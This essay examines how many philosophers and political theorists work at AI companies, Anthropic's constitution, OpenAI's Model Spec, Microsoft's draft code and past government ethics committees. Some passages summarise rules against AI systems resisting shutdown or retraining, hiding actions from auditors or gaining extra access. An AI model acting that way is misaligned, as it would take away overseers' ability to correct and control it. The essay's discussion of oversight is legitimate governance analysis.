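AI companies have usually made most of the decisions about a model before a public panel hears about it, so a political theorist who wanted to affect those decisions might do better to work for the company. AI companies are hiring philosophers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June that the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them", according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). Benjamin Sutherland, who covered the trend for The Economist, couldn't get good numbers, but he said in KALW's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026) that philosophers hold fairly senior posts and write the documents that shape how models behave.

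### Who works where

The fullest public list is Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), which the philosophy news site published in March and updated in July. Readers added more names in the comments. The list and a report in the Observer together name 16 people who appear to work for four large developers. The list rarely mentions their specialisms, so the table below classifies them by their academic work.

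| Main field | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Political theory | Iason Gabriel (Google) | 1 |
| Ethics, including medical and AI ethics | Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith (Anthropic); Geoff Keeling, Arianna Manzini, Johnny Søraker (Google) | 5 |
| Mind and cognitive science | Jackson Kernion (Anthropic); Julia Haas, Henry Shevlin (Google); Lisa Miracchi Titus (Meta) | 4 |
| Decision theory, logic and theory of knowledge | Harvey Lederman, Ben Levinstein (Anthropic); Adam Bales (Google) | 3 |
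| Other | Heather Whitney, law (Anthropic); Atoosa Kasirzadeh, philosophy of science (Google); Ken Archer, phenomenology (Microsoft) | 3 |

On the narrow count, Gabriel is the only political theorist, or 1 in 16 (6 percent). Whitney, a lawyer who did graduate work in philosophy, might bring the broad count to two. Some other classifications are debatable. Carlsmith, for instance, has written a good deal about who should have power in a world with advanced AI, though most people would call him a moral philosopher.

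The list probably misses some political theorists, because many of them trained in politics departments and readers of a philosophy site are less likely to know them than former colleagues in philosophy. It also names nobody who works at OpenAI now. Whitney used to work there, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, a former philosophy graduate student. The lack of current employees on the list is only weak evidence that OpenAI employs no philosophers, since the list depends on whom the site's readers know.

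Alex Karp, the most powerful person on the list, isn't in the table because Palantir, the company he runs, doesn't develop models of this kind. It sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces. Karp has a doctorate in social theory from Goethe University. He and two co-founders control nearly half the votes in the company, an arrangement that would worry a republican regardless of what Karp had studied.

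### Behaviour, moral status and control

The public descriptions of these jobs mostly concern how a model should behave. Askell and Carlsmith work on the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and Lederman joined them in July to work on "alignment and character". Gabriel leads Google DeepMind's work on AI and morality, and his theory of alignment is a search for principles that people with different values can accept. Companies also pay for this kind of work by the hour. The philosopher Samuel Elgin wrote in a comment on the Daily Nous list that he gives a model a moral dilemma, asks what people ought to do and why, challenges the weak points in its argument, and reports to the company on how well it reasoned.

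Others work on moral status, meaning whether a model has interests people should respect for its own sake. Keeling studies AI welfare at Google. Shevlin's job at Google DeepMind covers machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for AGI. Anthropic has a team working on the welfare of its models. This work bears on political control. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the Observer that giving AI systems rights too early could make it harder for society to regulate them.

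No description of these 16 jobs makes it anyone's main task to consider who should control the company and its systems. Gabriel is the best qualified to do so. Titus works on AI policy at Meta, but a policy manager normally advises, on her employer's behalf, on what governments should do about the company. Whatever the companies' philosophers have contributed on control is mostly in the documents that set out how models should behave.

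### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

The longest of these documents is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. Askell, its primary author, wrote most of the text, and Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. Their colleagues Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky, who are not philosophers by profession, also made significant contributions. Anthropic also credits several Claude models. Two philosophers did most of the writing, so Sutherland is right about this case, but neither philosopher is a political theorist on the narrow count.

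In the acknowledgements, Anthropic thanks about 15 outsiders for comments. They include the moral philosopher William MacAskill, the Catholic bishop Paul Tighe, and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who might belong in the broad count. Two others, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, had written a study of how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. Anthropic also discussed Claude's moral framework with religious thinkers. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that he thought the company had realised its power was "kind of outstripping their in-house wisdom".

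Much of the commentary on the constitution is about which moral theory it follows. Sutherland thinks Claude's insistence on honesty is a sign of deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. Lawfare, introducing an interview with Askell, instead describes the constitution as grounded in virtue ethics and practical judgement. Lawfare's description is closer to the text, in which Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. But even a company that picked the correct moral theory would need the right to choose one for everyone who uses its model.

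Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a section on concentrated power. It notes that anyone trying to seize power illegitimately used to need many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI could remove that check by doing their work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse in their place, even when Anthropic makes the request. Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a process widely recognised as fair, whether anyone can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do.

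Suppose a president's aide asks Claude to plan the postponement of an election after a flood. Claude can help if the law allows a one-month delay, the courts can review it, and the president has announced it. It should refuse if the aide wants a pretext for the delay and a list of judges to dismiss beforehand. Claude would have only seconds to respond to a harder case that theorists could debate for years, in which the president's party has a majority in parliament and openly votes for a two-year delay while the courts stay open. The process is lawful and public, but voters can't remove the people who made the decision until it is too late to matter.

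A political theorist might also have questioned the first of the three tests, because wide recognition establishes legitimacy only in Weber's descriptive sense. Most people in a country might accept an election as fair even though one ethnic group can't vote. Some of these cases would fail the accountability test, because the excluded group has no way to hold anyone to account.

The larger problem is that Anthropic can retrain Claude. The constitution ranks human oversight above Claude's other ethical commitments so that people can correct a model whose training has gone wrong. This is a good reason, since nobody can yet check a model's values reliably. But although Claude may refuse to help Anthropic seize power, it should not resist if Anthropic retrains it to be more cooperative. Protection against Anthropic therefore depends on people who could stop the company, such as its directors,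 its staff or a government. Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution, and expects to. The constitution covers only Claude models for general use. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, so their customers may be working under different rules.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and the "hundreds of moral philosophers"

OpenAI's staff write its equivalent, the Model Spec, which the company publishes in its own name. In the 2025 version, OpenAI commits to the principle that humanity should control how people use AI and shape its behaviour. It also rules out using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. These commitments partly overlap with Anthropic's section on power but give a model less help in telling legitimate from illegitimate uses of power. The Model Spec also leaves unclear who acts for humanity. It places OpenAI's rules above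 the instructions of developers and users, so in practice OpenAI decides unless a government steps in.

OpenAI has given members of the public some say through its consultations, and Altman says it has also consulted experts. When the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked him in September 2025 whom OpenAI had consulted about ChatGPT's morals, Altman replied, "We consulted like hundreds of moral philosophers," along with people who had thought about the ethics of technology. He added that the company had to make some decisions in the end. *The Disturbing Sam Altman Interview That Should Alarm Us All* quotes the exchange. The Atlantic reported in June 2026 that OpenAI could give no details of this consultation.

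The claim could still be true in some sense. Several hundred philosophers might have done piecework of the kind Elgin describes, though he doesn't name the companies he has worked for. A company could fairly say it had consulted such people about how well its model reasons, but it would be misleading to say it had consulted them about which values the model should have, because nobody had asked them that. OpenAI could settle the matter without naming anyone, by publishing roughly how many philosophers it consulted, when, on what questions, and one or two rules it changed as a result. Until it does, Altman's remark is very weak evidence that philosophers influenced the Model Spec, and no evidence about political theorists, whom he didn't mention.

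Carlson wanted to know where ChatGPT gets its ethics, and was partly worried about who had the authority to decide them. Consulting hundreds of advisers doesn't address that concern, because the company still makes the decision itself. Later in the interview, Altman gave a more useful answer when he said that people should hold him accountable, because he or the board could overrule the staff who write the rules. This identifies who has the power, but ChatGPT's users cannot remove Altman or the board.

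### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, after five or six months of work. Its public account of the process, as the press reported it, doesn't name the people who wrote the code or advised on it. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* lists the fields Microsoft consulted as AI, law, ethics, philosophy, linguistics and public policy. Microsoft also spoke to business leaders and held public focus groups, then gave everyone six weeks to comment. The advisers in philosophy, law or public policy may have included a political theorist, but an outsider can't tell.

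The draft is stricter on human control than on most other things. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), a model must accept any attempt to interrupt it, correct it or shut it down. It may not set its own goals, gain extra access, hide its actions from auditors or keep working after its authorisation expires. The code overrides the policies of the business that deploys the model, and those policies override the user's instructions.

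These rules deal with the danger that AI will take power for itself. A separate danger is that people will use AI to concentrate power in their own hands. Obedience could make this worse, because an official who wants to abuse his position will prefer a model that stays within its authorised scope and never objects. Microsoft's absolute constraints would stop some abuses, since they forbid a model to help with mass surveillance of civilians, large-scale manipulation, or persecution. But Microsoft acknowledges that some authorised organisations, including some in national security and public safety, may need abilities that its ordinary settings don't allow. A theorist would want to know who authorises these organisations, whether anyone outside Microsoft and the government can object, and when the authorisation expires.

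Microsoft asked the public some good questions, such as whether "human flourishing" is concrete enough to test. Political theorists could help answer that question, since the meaning of flourishing is also the weak point in Danielle Allen's programme. Microsoft planned to publish a revised code by the end of 2026 and to train models on it from 2027.

Microsoft and Anthropic both consulted philosophers but reached very different positions on moral status. Anthropic's constitution states that the company is deeply uncertain whether Claude could have moral status. Microsoft asserts that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. Both companies can find reputable philosophers who agree with them, so a list of the experts a company consulted does little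 to explain why it chose its position, unless the list also identifies which of them disagreed.

### Boards and trustees

A document about model behaviour binds a company only as far as its leaders want it to, so political theorists might be more useful on the bodies that can overrule a chief executive, though hardly any serve on them.

A non-profit foundation owns part of OpenAI and appoints the company's directors. At the end of 2025 the foundation's board consisted mostly of business executives, including Altman. The others had backgrounds in medicine, computer science, law and the army. None of them would be in either count. One of them, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, chairs a safety committee that can stop the release of a model. His training equips him to judge how likely a model is to help an attacker, but not how much of that risk should fall on more than a billion users.

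Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. By early 2026, seven people had served on it. Most came from global health, charities, national security or AI research. The exception is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who joined in January 2026. He has a doctorate in political science and has written about how government agencies ought to use their powers, so he qualifies under the broad count but probably not the narrow one. One in seven is a higher share than among the philosophers on the companies' staff.

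The trust is an attempt to settle who should control an AI company. A political theorist would say that it gives some power to people who don't profit from the company, which should make them readier to put safety before revenue. But the trustees choose their own successors, so the public they are meant to benefit can't remove them. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent. Investors could use that clause to prevail, as Lazar and Pascal expect them to. Anthropic defended the arrangement as an experiment that might need correcting.

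Google DeepMind, where Gabriel works, has no such body. It is part of Alphabet, whose two founders hold a majority of the votes. The only company in the table that definitely employs a political theorist therefore has one of the most concentrated forms of control.

### Ethics washing

Critics accuse AI companies of ethics washing, or using ethics for show. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports the argument that employing philosophers suggests to the public both that a company cares about safety and that its models are so advanced that serious people have to think about them. It also reports fears that philosophical research could become a branch of marketing. Another complaint, which The Week takes from The Atlantic, is that philosophy is slow and AI companies are in a hurry, so the money may produce a rush of poor work.

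Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, disagrees. He told the Observer that the companies are hiring good people who "probe the issues", not people who would only do public relations or explain the company to the public. He is well placed to judge philosophers' abilities, and he once supervised Shevlin, one of Google DeepMind's hires. That gives him better information about the appointment but may also make him view it more kindly.

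He is probably right about the quality of the hires, but that doesn't refute the charge, because a company that cared only about its reputation would want good philosophers too. Suppose you start out thinking a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90 percent of sincere companies and 70 percent of insincere ones would hire good philosophers, learning that it has hired them raises the probability that it is sincere from 50 percent to only 56 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.6). Now suppose 30 percent of sincere companies, but only 3 percent of insincere ones, would give up a large contract because their philosophers objected. Learning that a company had done this would raise the probability to 91 percent (0.3 ÷ 0.33). These numbers are invented, but with any realistic ones, what a company gives up would be better evidence of its sincerity than whom it hires.

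The best case of this kind so far is Anthropic's refusal, earlier in 2026, to let the US government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, although this put government business at risk. Oisín Keohane, a philosopher at Dundee, raised the case when The Irish Times asked him whether philosophy can make AI ethical. He also warned that "anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it", in remarks reproduced in the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution* (2026). The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will risk business for a position about power, but much weaker evidence of its philosophers' influence, because Amodei might have refused without them.

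Companies could supply better evidence by publishing a draft of a behaviour document next to the final version, with the reasons for the main changes, or by saying how often a philosopher's objection had delayed a product. They could also say whether philosophers see a model before its release date is fixed. If philosophers see it only afterwards, they are probably there to explain the decision.

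On present evidence, "ethics washing" poorly describes the work on model behaviour, at least at Anthropic. Askell wrote most of a document that Anthropic uses in training, and few companies would give that job to somebody they had hired for show. The charge has more force against Altman's claim about hundreds of philosophers. That claim reassured people, but his company couldn't support it. The charge hardly applies to the question of who should control the companies, because they have barely claimed to employ anyone to think about it.

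### Working for the company

A philosopher inside a company learns things that outsiders don't, and can change a rule before millions of people use the model. But her employer pays her, decides what she works on and can dismiss her. The Week asks whether a pay cheque from a for-profit AI company might compromise the research. It might, even if nobody tells her what to write. A philosopher who thinks that nobody should build AGI without the public's permission is unlikely to apply for the job, and one who comes to think so after joining has a strong reason to work on something else.

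Carlsmith announced his move from Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025). The long post included his views on whether people worried about AI safety should work at AI companies. He noted that he was speaking only for himself, and that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, which was before he had started at Anthropic. There is no sign that the staff changed anything, and he deserves credit for telling readers. But a professor writing about Anthropic wouldn't normally send its press office a draft.

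Kokotajlo's case was more serious. He left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, and the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not enforce them, and he kept the shares. Most people in his position would probably have signed, and readers would not have known why they were silent.

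A philosopher's independence from the company that employs her depends a good deal on whether she has another job to return to. Lederman is on leave from the University of Texas and says he will continue to teach at New York University, so he could quit Anthropic without ending his career. Titus was a tenured associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania before she went to Meta, and a second tenured post in philosophy is hard to get. Companies could make independence easier to keep by hiring more people on leave, paying them in salary instead of shares, and promising in their contracts that they may publish criticism without clearance, except where it would reveal a security flaw or a trade secret. Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's directors could then ask a political theorist with such a contract to write about who ought to control her employer, or she could do so on her own initiative.

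## What decides whether theorists' advice is used

A political theorist with a secure contract could write about who should control her employer, but someone with power would still have to act on it. Governments have asked philosophers for advice for much longer than AI companies have, with very mixed results. Two British committees and a European one show the range.

| | Embryology, UK | Obscenity, UK | AI, EU |
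|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Recommend policy on fertility treatment and embryo research (1982) | Review the law on obscenity and film censorship (1977) | Write ethics guidelines and recommend policy (2018) |
| Philosophers' role | Mary Warnock chaired | Bernard Williams chaired | Four or five of 52 members |
| Main recommendation | License embryo research and ban it after 14 days | Ban only what harms people in the making, and keep other offensive material out of sight | Seven voluntary requirements, followed by a call to consider binding rules |
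| Fate | An Act of Parliament in 1990 | Parliament took a few parts | Much of it reached the AI Act, some in a weaker form |

Neither Warnock nor Williams was mainly a political theorist, though Williams later wrote about what makes governments legitimate. The cases are therefore evidence about philosophers in general, and three cases can suggest causes but cannot prove them.

### The fourteen-day limit

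In 1978 doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived outside the body. Scientists could now study living human embryos in a laboratory, and no British law regulated this research. In 1982 the government asked Warnock, a moral philosopher who had already led an inquiry into special education, to chair a committee of 16.

The committee reported in 1984. It considered how people ought to treat an embryo without trying to settle when one becomes a person. It recommended that a new authority license research, and that research on an embryo more than 14 days old be a crime. At about that age a groove called the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins. This made 14 days a reasonable limit, though not the only possible one, and Warnock defended a fixed number partly because anyone can count to 14. She thought most people wanted some limit that nobody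 could cross, even if they disagreed about where to put it.

Seven members of her committee published dissents. Three opposed all research on embryos and four more opposed creating embryos for research, so the committee supported creating them by only nine to seven. In 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, but its opponents delayed it until it ran out of time. Scientists and patients spent the next five years campaigning for the research. In 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow it, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act created the licensing authority and adopted the 14-day limit.

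James Wilson, a philosopher at University College London, cites the inquiry in *The marketplace of ideas* as a celebrated example of philosophers' influence. The evidence for that is good, since the Act contains the committee's limit and its licensing authority, and without the report Parliament might well have passed a ban like Powell's. But Warnock had powerful allies in the scientists, and Parliament did not accept all of the committee's proposals. Most of the committee wanted to outlaw all surrogacy agencies, but a 1985 Act outlawed only commercial ones.

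### A report for a different government

English law counts a publication as obscene if it tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read it. Juries have never found this test easy to apply. In 1977 a Labour home secretary asked Williams to chair a committee on the subject, and in 1979 the committee proposed basing the law on harm instead. The law would ban pictures and films only if making them had involved physical injury or the sexual exploitation of children. Shops could sell other offensive pictures to adults, out of public view. Text without pictures would not be restricted at all.

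By the time Williams reported, Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives had won an election. They had not asked for the report and had little to gain from relaxing the law on pornography. Williams had proposed letting adults buy more in exchange for passers-by seeing less, and Parliament adopted roughly the second half of that bargain. It restricted indecent public displays in 1981 and let councils license sex shops from 1982, but it kept the "deprave and corrupt" test, which is still in force.

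Philosophers still admire the report's reasoning, so bad arguments probably don't explain its failure. The change of government is a better explanation, though a Labour government with a small majority might also have been nervous about the report.

### The EU's expert group

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. Accounts of its make-up differ. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who sat on the group, gave one account to the European Parliament (Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*). A later investigation, EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), contains another, and the Commission gave its own figures for the final membership (Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*).

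| Count | Total | Industry | Academia | Civil society | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger | 52 | 23 | 19 | 10 | No separate figure |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| Breton | 50 | 23 | 17 | 6 | 4 |

The totals probably differ mostly because some members left and others replaced them. They also depend on how one classifies lobbyists. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta add trade associations to the 23 companies, which brings the count to 26, half of the original 52 members.

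Commissioner Thierry Breton, who answered for the group, said that its two reports covered much more than ethics and that it needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. But EUobserver found internal documents showing that the Commission had planned for fewer companies and more civil society experts.

Daily Nous' *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* lists five members who worked in philosophy: Mark Coeckelbergh, Luciano Floridi, Eric Hilgendorf, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Metzinger. Metzinger counted four, perhaps because Hilgendorf is a professor of criminal law as well as legal philosophy. None was a political theorist under the narrow definition, though Hilgendorf might qualify under the broad one. Coeckelbergh had not yet written most of his work on democracy and AI.

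### How the red lines disappeared

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had to draw up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever their benefits. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated face recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are.

Metzinger says the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Industry members had threatened to leave if the word stayed. The guidelines, published in April 2019, listed "critical concerns" but no red lines.

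Metzinger called this ethics washing, meaning ethical debate organised to delay, avoid or replace regulation. But in the slides where he complained that industry dominated the guidelines, he also described them as an excellent first step and much better than anything China or the United States had.

Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, supports much of his account. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had worked to get the term "red lines" removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on that, but she has praised the group as very diverse.

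Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes a fairer process (Smuha 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The members adopted the guidelines by consensus, so in her view no faction could impose its opinions on the rest. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but none did. She adds that members often didn't divide by sector on the most controversial points.

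Her account of consensus is only partly right. Requiring consensus stops a faction from putting things into a text, but it also helps the faction keep things out if the others believe it will walk away. Her examples of divisions that cut across sectors are about other subjects, such as artificial general intelligence, so they don't contradict what Metzinger says about the red lines.

They do fit what happened to another passage. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, including AI systems that become too intelligent for people to control, which Metzinger thought very unlikely but worth a warning. According to Klöver and Fanta, the members who threatened to withdraw over it were two academics, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum. The section shrank to a footnote saying that many members considered such risks unrealistic. Metzinger's judgement has held up better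 than that of the colleagues who overruled him. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped Metzinger with drafting, confirms that none of their joint work survived (Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

The evidence that industry members pressed for the red lines to be deleted is fairly good, but the evidence that they would really have left the group is weaker. No transcripts of the meetings are public, and Metzinger and Pachl were both on the losing side. Still, three weeks before the guidelines came out, Metzinger had told Parliament that the red lines were gone, and nobody seems to dispute that he had been asked to write some.

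### What reached the AI Act

The guidelines kept a very general red line. They state that some rights are absolute, and that nobody should go ahead with a system if it involves no ethically acceptable trade-off. But they don't name any such system, so a company could accept the guidelines in full without changing what it does.

Less than three months later, the same group proposed a red line in its second report, on policy and investment, which asked the Commission to ban the mass scoring of individuals, as Engadget reported in *Experts urge EU to ban AI-designed social credit ranking systems* (2019). The report also called for tighter limits on biometrics and for criteria for future red lines. Perhaps industry members minded less because few European companies sold scoring systems, or because this report was addressed to governments. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations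 of the EU High-Level Expert*, objected that the group still neglected the power underlying the digital economy, the subject a political theorist would have been most likely to raise.

Five years later, the four red lines had fared as follows.

| Proposed red line | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Banned where it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated setting |
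| Automated face recognition | Police may not use it live in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or stopping a terrorist attack |
| AI in disguise | Allowed, but people must generally be told that they are dealing with AI |
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |

The seven requirements, which cover human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability, and social and environmental well-being, were also only partly adopted. EUobserver reports that the Commission used five of them in the law it proposed in 2021. In a footnote, the Commission called environmental and social well-being "too vague for a legal act". The final Act's preamble includes all seven as voluntary principles. Its binding rules for high-risk systems include human oversight, record-keeping and checks before sale, which resemble measures put forward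 in the second report for the Commission to consider.

The Commission reused the group's categories and credited it, which is good evidence that the group influenced the requirements. The bans are harder to attribute to the group. China's scoring of citizens was already notorious, and many members of the European Parliament wanted to ban such scoring and restrict face recognition, so the law might have contained similar bans even if the group had never met.

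Some of the group's members thought at the time that they had failed. In April 2020, Coeckelbergh and Metzinger complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had released a White Paper on AI without the group's direct input or its final results. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". But Palladino, in *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*, finds that the White Paper did draw on the group's guidelines and on feedback from organisations that had tried them out.

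Concerns about long-term risks had less visible effect on the 2021 proposal. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. A paragraph about superintelligence in 2019 might not have changed that, but it would have given someone a reason to ask about such models.

### Whether governments can use philosophy

Wilson thinks British philosophers have little influence partly because the government lacks absorptive capacity. The term comes from Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's research on companies, and means the ability to recognise the value of new information, assimilate it and apply it. The British government has 25 chief scientific advisers, a Government Office for Science, and a council that advises the prime minister on science and technology, but no equivalent adviser, office or council for the humanities. Many officials studied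 philosophy at university, but their jobs don't include translating it for use in government.

Wilson compares the official to someone who wants a fish finger sandwich. Philosophers offer a sourdough starter kit and some fresh fish, while everyone else is selling sandwiches. Suppose an official has until Friday to decide whether companies should have a right of appeal when the government delays a model. She finds a 40-page article on domination and a company's two-page briefing with a draft clause attached. She will probably use the briefing, even if the article is better.

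The figures of 25 and zero show where the government has put its effort, but not whether a humanities adviser would make philosophers more influential. Showing that would take a comparison with a government that has one. Warnock succeeded without one. An official inquiry brings some capacity of its own, because civil servants run it and its report ends in recommendations that lawyers can turn into clauses, but Williams had the same advantages and achieved much less.

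Wilson also doubts that philosophy offers much knowledge that governments can adopt as they adopt engineering knowledge. Philosophers disagree so deeply that an official can seldom tell which established view is right. He thinks officials would get more from philosophers' ability to reframe a problem, describe experiences that people have overlooked and find inconsistencies. These skills are close to what Mintz-Woo calls weak moral expertise.

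### Competitors, incentives and idealised theory

A government that could use philosophy might still prefer other advice. Wilson describes policy advice as a market in which philosophers compete with other departments, think tanks, unions, companies, charities and private citizens, most of whom also appeal to widely shared values. The buyers decide whether philosophers offer anything special. He recalls that the House of Lords had four philosophers 25 years ago, and that Onora O'Neill is the only one left. This is decent evidence that philosophers have lost standing in British politics, but not that competitors took their place.

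Academic incentives probably matter less than they used to. Volacu complains that journals and hiring committees reward familiar topics, but British research funders now also pay universities for showing that their work has had an effect outside academia. This counted for a quarter of the score in the 2021 national assessment. Wilson still finds it hard to name a recent equivalent of Warnock, and if incentives were the main obstacle, we would expect at least a few by now.

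He puts more weight on idealised theory. Philosophers tend to reject a theory if anyone can find a counterexample, so they spend much of their time on strange cases and leave out history, institutions and cost. Officials want something that will improve matters this year. A philosopher may want a definition of legitimate control over AI that survives every objection, while the official needs to know whether a regulator should be able to delay a model for 14 days or 30.

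Warnock's success fits this explanation well, since she avoided the question of personhood and recommended a 14-day limit on embryo research. But Williams also wrote a practical report, and "do not score citizens" is concrete advice. Idealised theory, like weak absorptive capacity, seems to better explain why officials never read most philosophers than why they reject advice from the ones they appoint.

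### Time and political demand

The EU group had nine months to produce its guidelines. Smuha compares it with another Commission group that had the same amount of time and only nine members. AlgorithmWatch's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* reports criticism that the members met in 14 parallel working groups and had too little time to deliberate. The members wanted to test their checklist for developers on real cases before releasing it, but ran out of time. The Commission then agreed to a trial period.

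Warnock's committee took two years, and Parliament took six more. Britain could wait that long because medical and research bodies had set up a voluntary licensing authority in 1985, which held scientists to the 14-day limit while politicians argued. Advisers on advanced AI would have as much time only if companies accepted a similar limit in the meantime. Officials settled the GPT-5.6 delay in about two weeks, too little time for any committee to do its work.

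Political demand best explains all three cases. Speed doesn't explain what happened to Williams, who took about as long as Warnock. British ministers needed some rule on embryos because the public was alarmed and the science was advancing, but Thatcher's ministers did not need a more liberal law on pornography. In Brussels, Ursula von der Leyen promised in 2019 to propose AI legislation within 100 days of becoming Commission president. She missed the deadline, but her officials needed material for a law, and the group had just written some.

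This explanation needs care, because it is easy to assume in hindsight that politicians wanted whatever they adopted. In the EU case there is independent evidence, since von der Leyen made her promise well before the Commission chose which requirements to use. The explanation also suggests that advice nobody wants this year may be worth writing down for a government that will want it later.

### Industry influence

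Companies could have influenced the EU group through their own seats or through money they gave to other members' institutions. The evidence for the first is stronger, because of the red lines. Yet industry members didn't always win. When Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's own guidelines into the text, other members refused, according to EUobserver. Palladino studied the published views of 40 members and found that they agreed on most principles and differed mainly over regulation, with business members warning against heavy rules. One would expect companies to use whatever power they had on regulation.

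EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions funded by large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, for example, though he says that funders have no influence on his work. The computer scientist Mohamed Abdalla suggests a subtler effect. He thinks critics of the companies are less likely to apply for their money, so friendlier views become overrepresented among experts. But the digital rights group Access Now also took money from technology companies, and it pushed for red lines. Its *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* criticised the expert group's second report for putting the spread of AI ahead of safeguards.

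Industry influence is therefore a good explanation for why the 2019 guidelines were weak, but it does not account well for the group's record as a whole, since two of the red lines became bans, with exceptions. It also explains little about the British cases. In Warnock's case, the organised interest was the scientists, who wanted what she recommended.

### A critical friend

Wilson's remedy is for philosophers to act as a "critical friend" to public institutions. A critical friend understands an institution's constraints and argues from the public interest instead of a favourite theory. She mostly accepts the institution's statement of the problem, but challenges it when the public interest requires. Wilson thinks philosophers who ignore an institution's constraints are in the same position as lobbyists, and that the system may be working well when officials ignore such philosophers.

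This would do most to address the problem of idealised theory, and it would help philosophers compete with other advisers. The danger is that the critical friend becomes less critical. Suppose a ministry asks how AI companies could consult the public more fairly. A philosopher advising it could spend a year improving how people are sampled and what they are asked without raising Lazar and Pascal's question of whether the companies should be making these decisions at all. If she does raise it, the ministry may not invite her back.

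Metzinger was less accommodating. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and he told it that Europe needed binding rules. Smuha replies that critics should have raised this with the Commission, which wrote the mandate. She has a point about procedure, but the Commission later decided that Europe needed binding rules.

### Humanities advisers

A chief humanities adviser with a small staff would directly improve officials' capacity to absorb theorists' advice. An official with a Friday deadline could call someone who already knew the literature on domination and could summarise it in two pages. An adviser in the building could also work faster than a committee.

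One risk is that a minister would appoint an adviser who agreed with him and then present her opinion as the philosophical view, which would depoliticize the question. She should therefore find people who disagree, make their arguments usable, and publish the briefs. She might also be too junior to be heard. A government could test this cheaply by appointing advisers in three departments and, after two years, comparing those departments' policy papers with papers from three similar departments without them. Readers who didn't know which departments had advisers could judge whether the value judgements in each paper were identified as such.

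The EU group preferred to increase the supply of AI ethicists. According to Coeckelbergh and Metzinger, it proposed 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university, but the White Paper left the proposal out. More professors would train more people whom governments and companies could hire. But if officials can't use the philosophy that already exists, the first effect would be to produce much more that they can't use.

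### Mixed panels

Putting philosophers on panels with engineers, officials and the people affected should make their advice more practical, and Holst recommends doing so, with safeguards. Mixed panels can also dilute industry influence, but only if industry holds a small enough share of the seats. The philosophers in the EU group did not prevail, even though it was a mixed panel.

A different voting rule might not have saved the red lines. A majority of 52 is 27, so the 23 company members needed only four others to delete them, or one if the trade associations are included. The Commission would have done better to appoint fewer companies, or to have the panel report its disagreements. Warnock's committee published its dissents, and Parliament still adopted its main proposals. If Metzinger had published his list as a minority opinion, readers could have compared it with the consensus. He had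 the right to do so but signed without using it, perhaps because he thought even a weak text was worth having.
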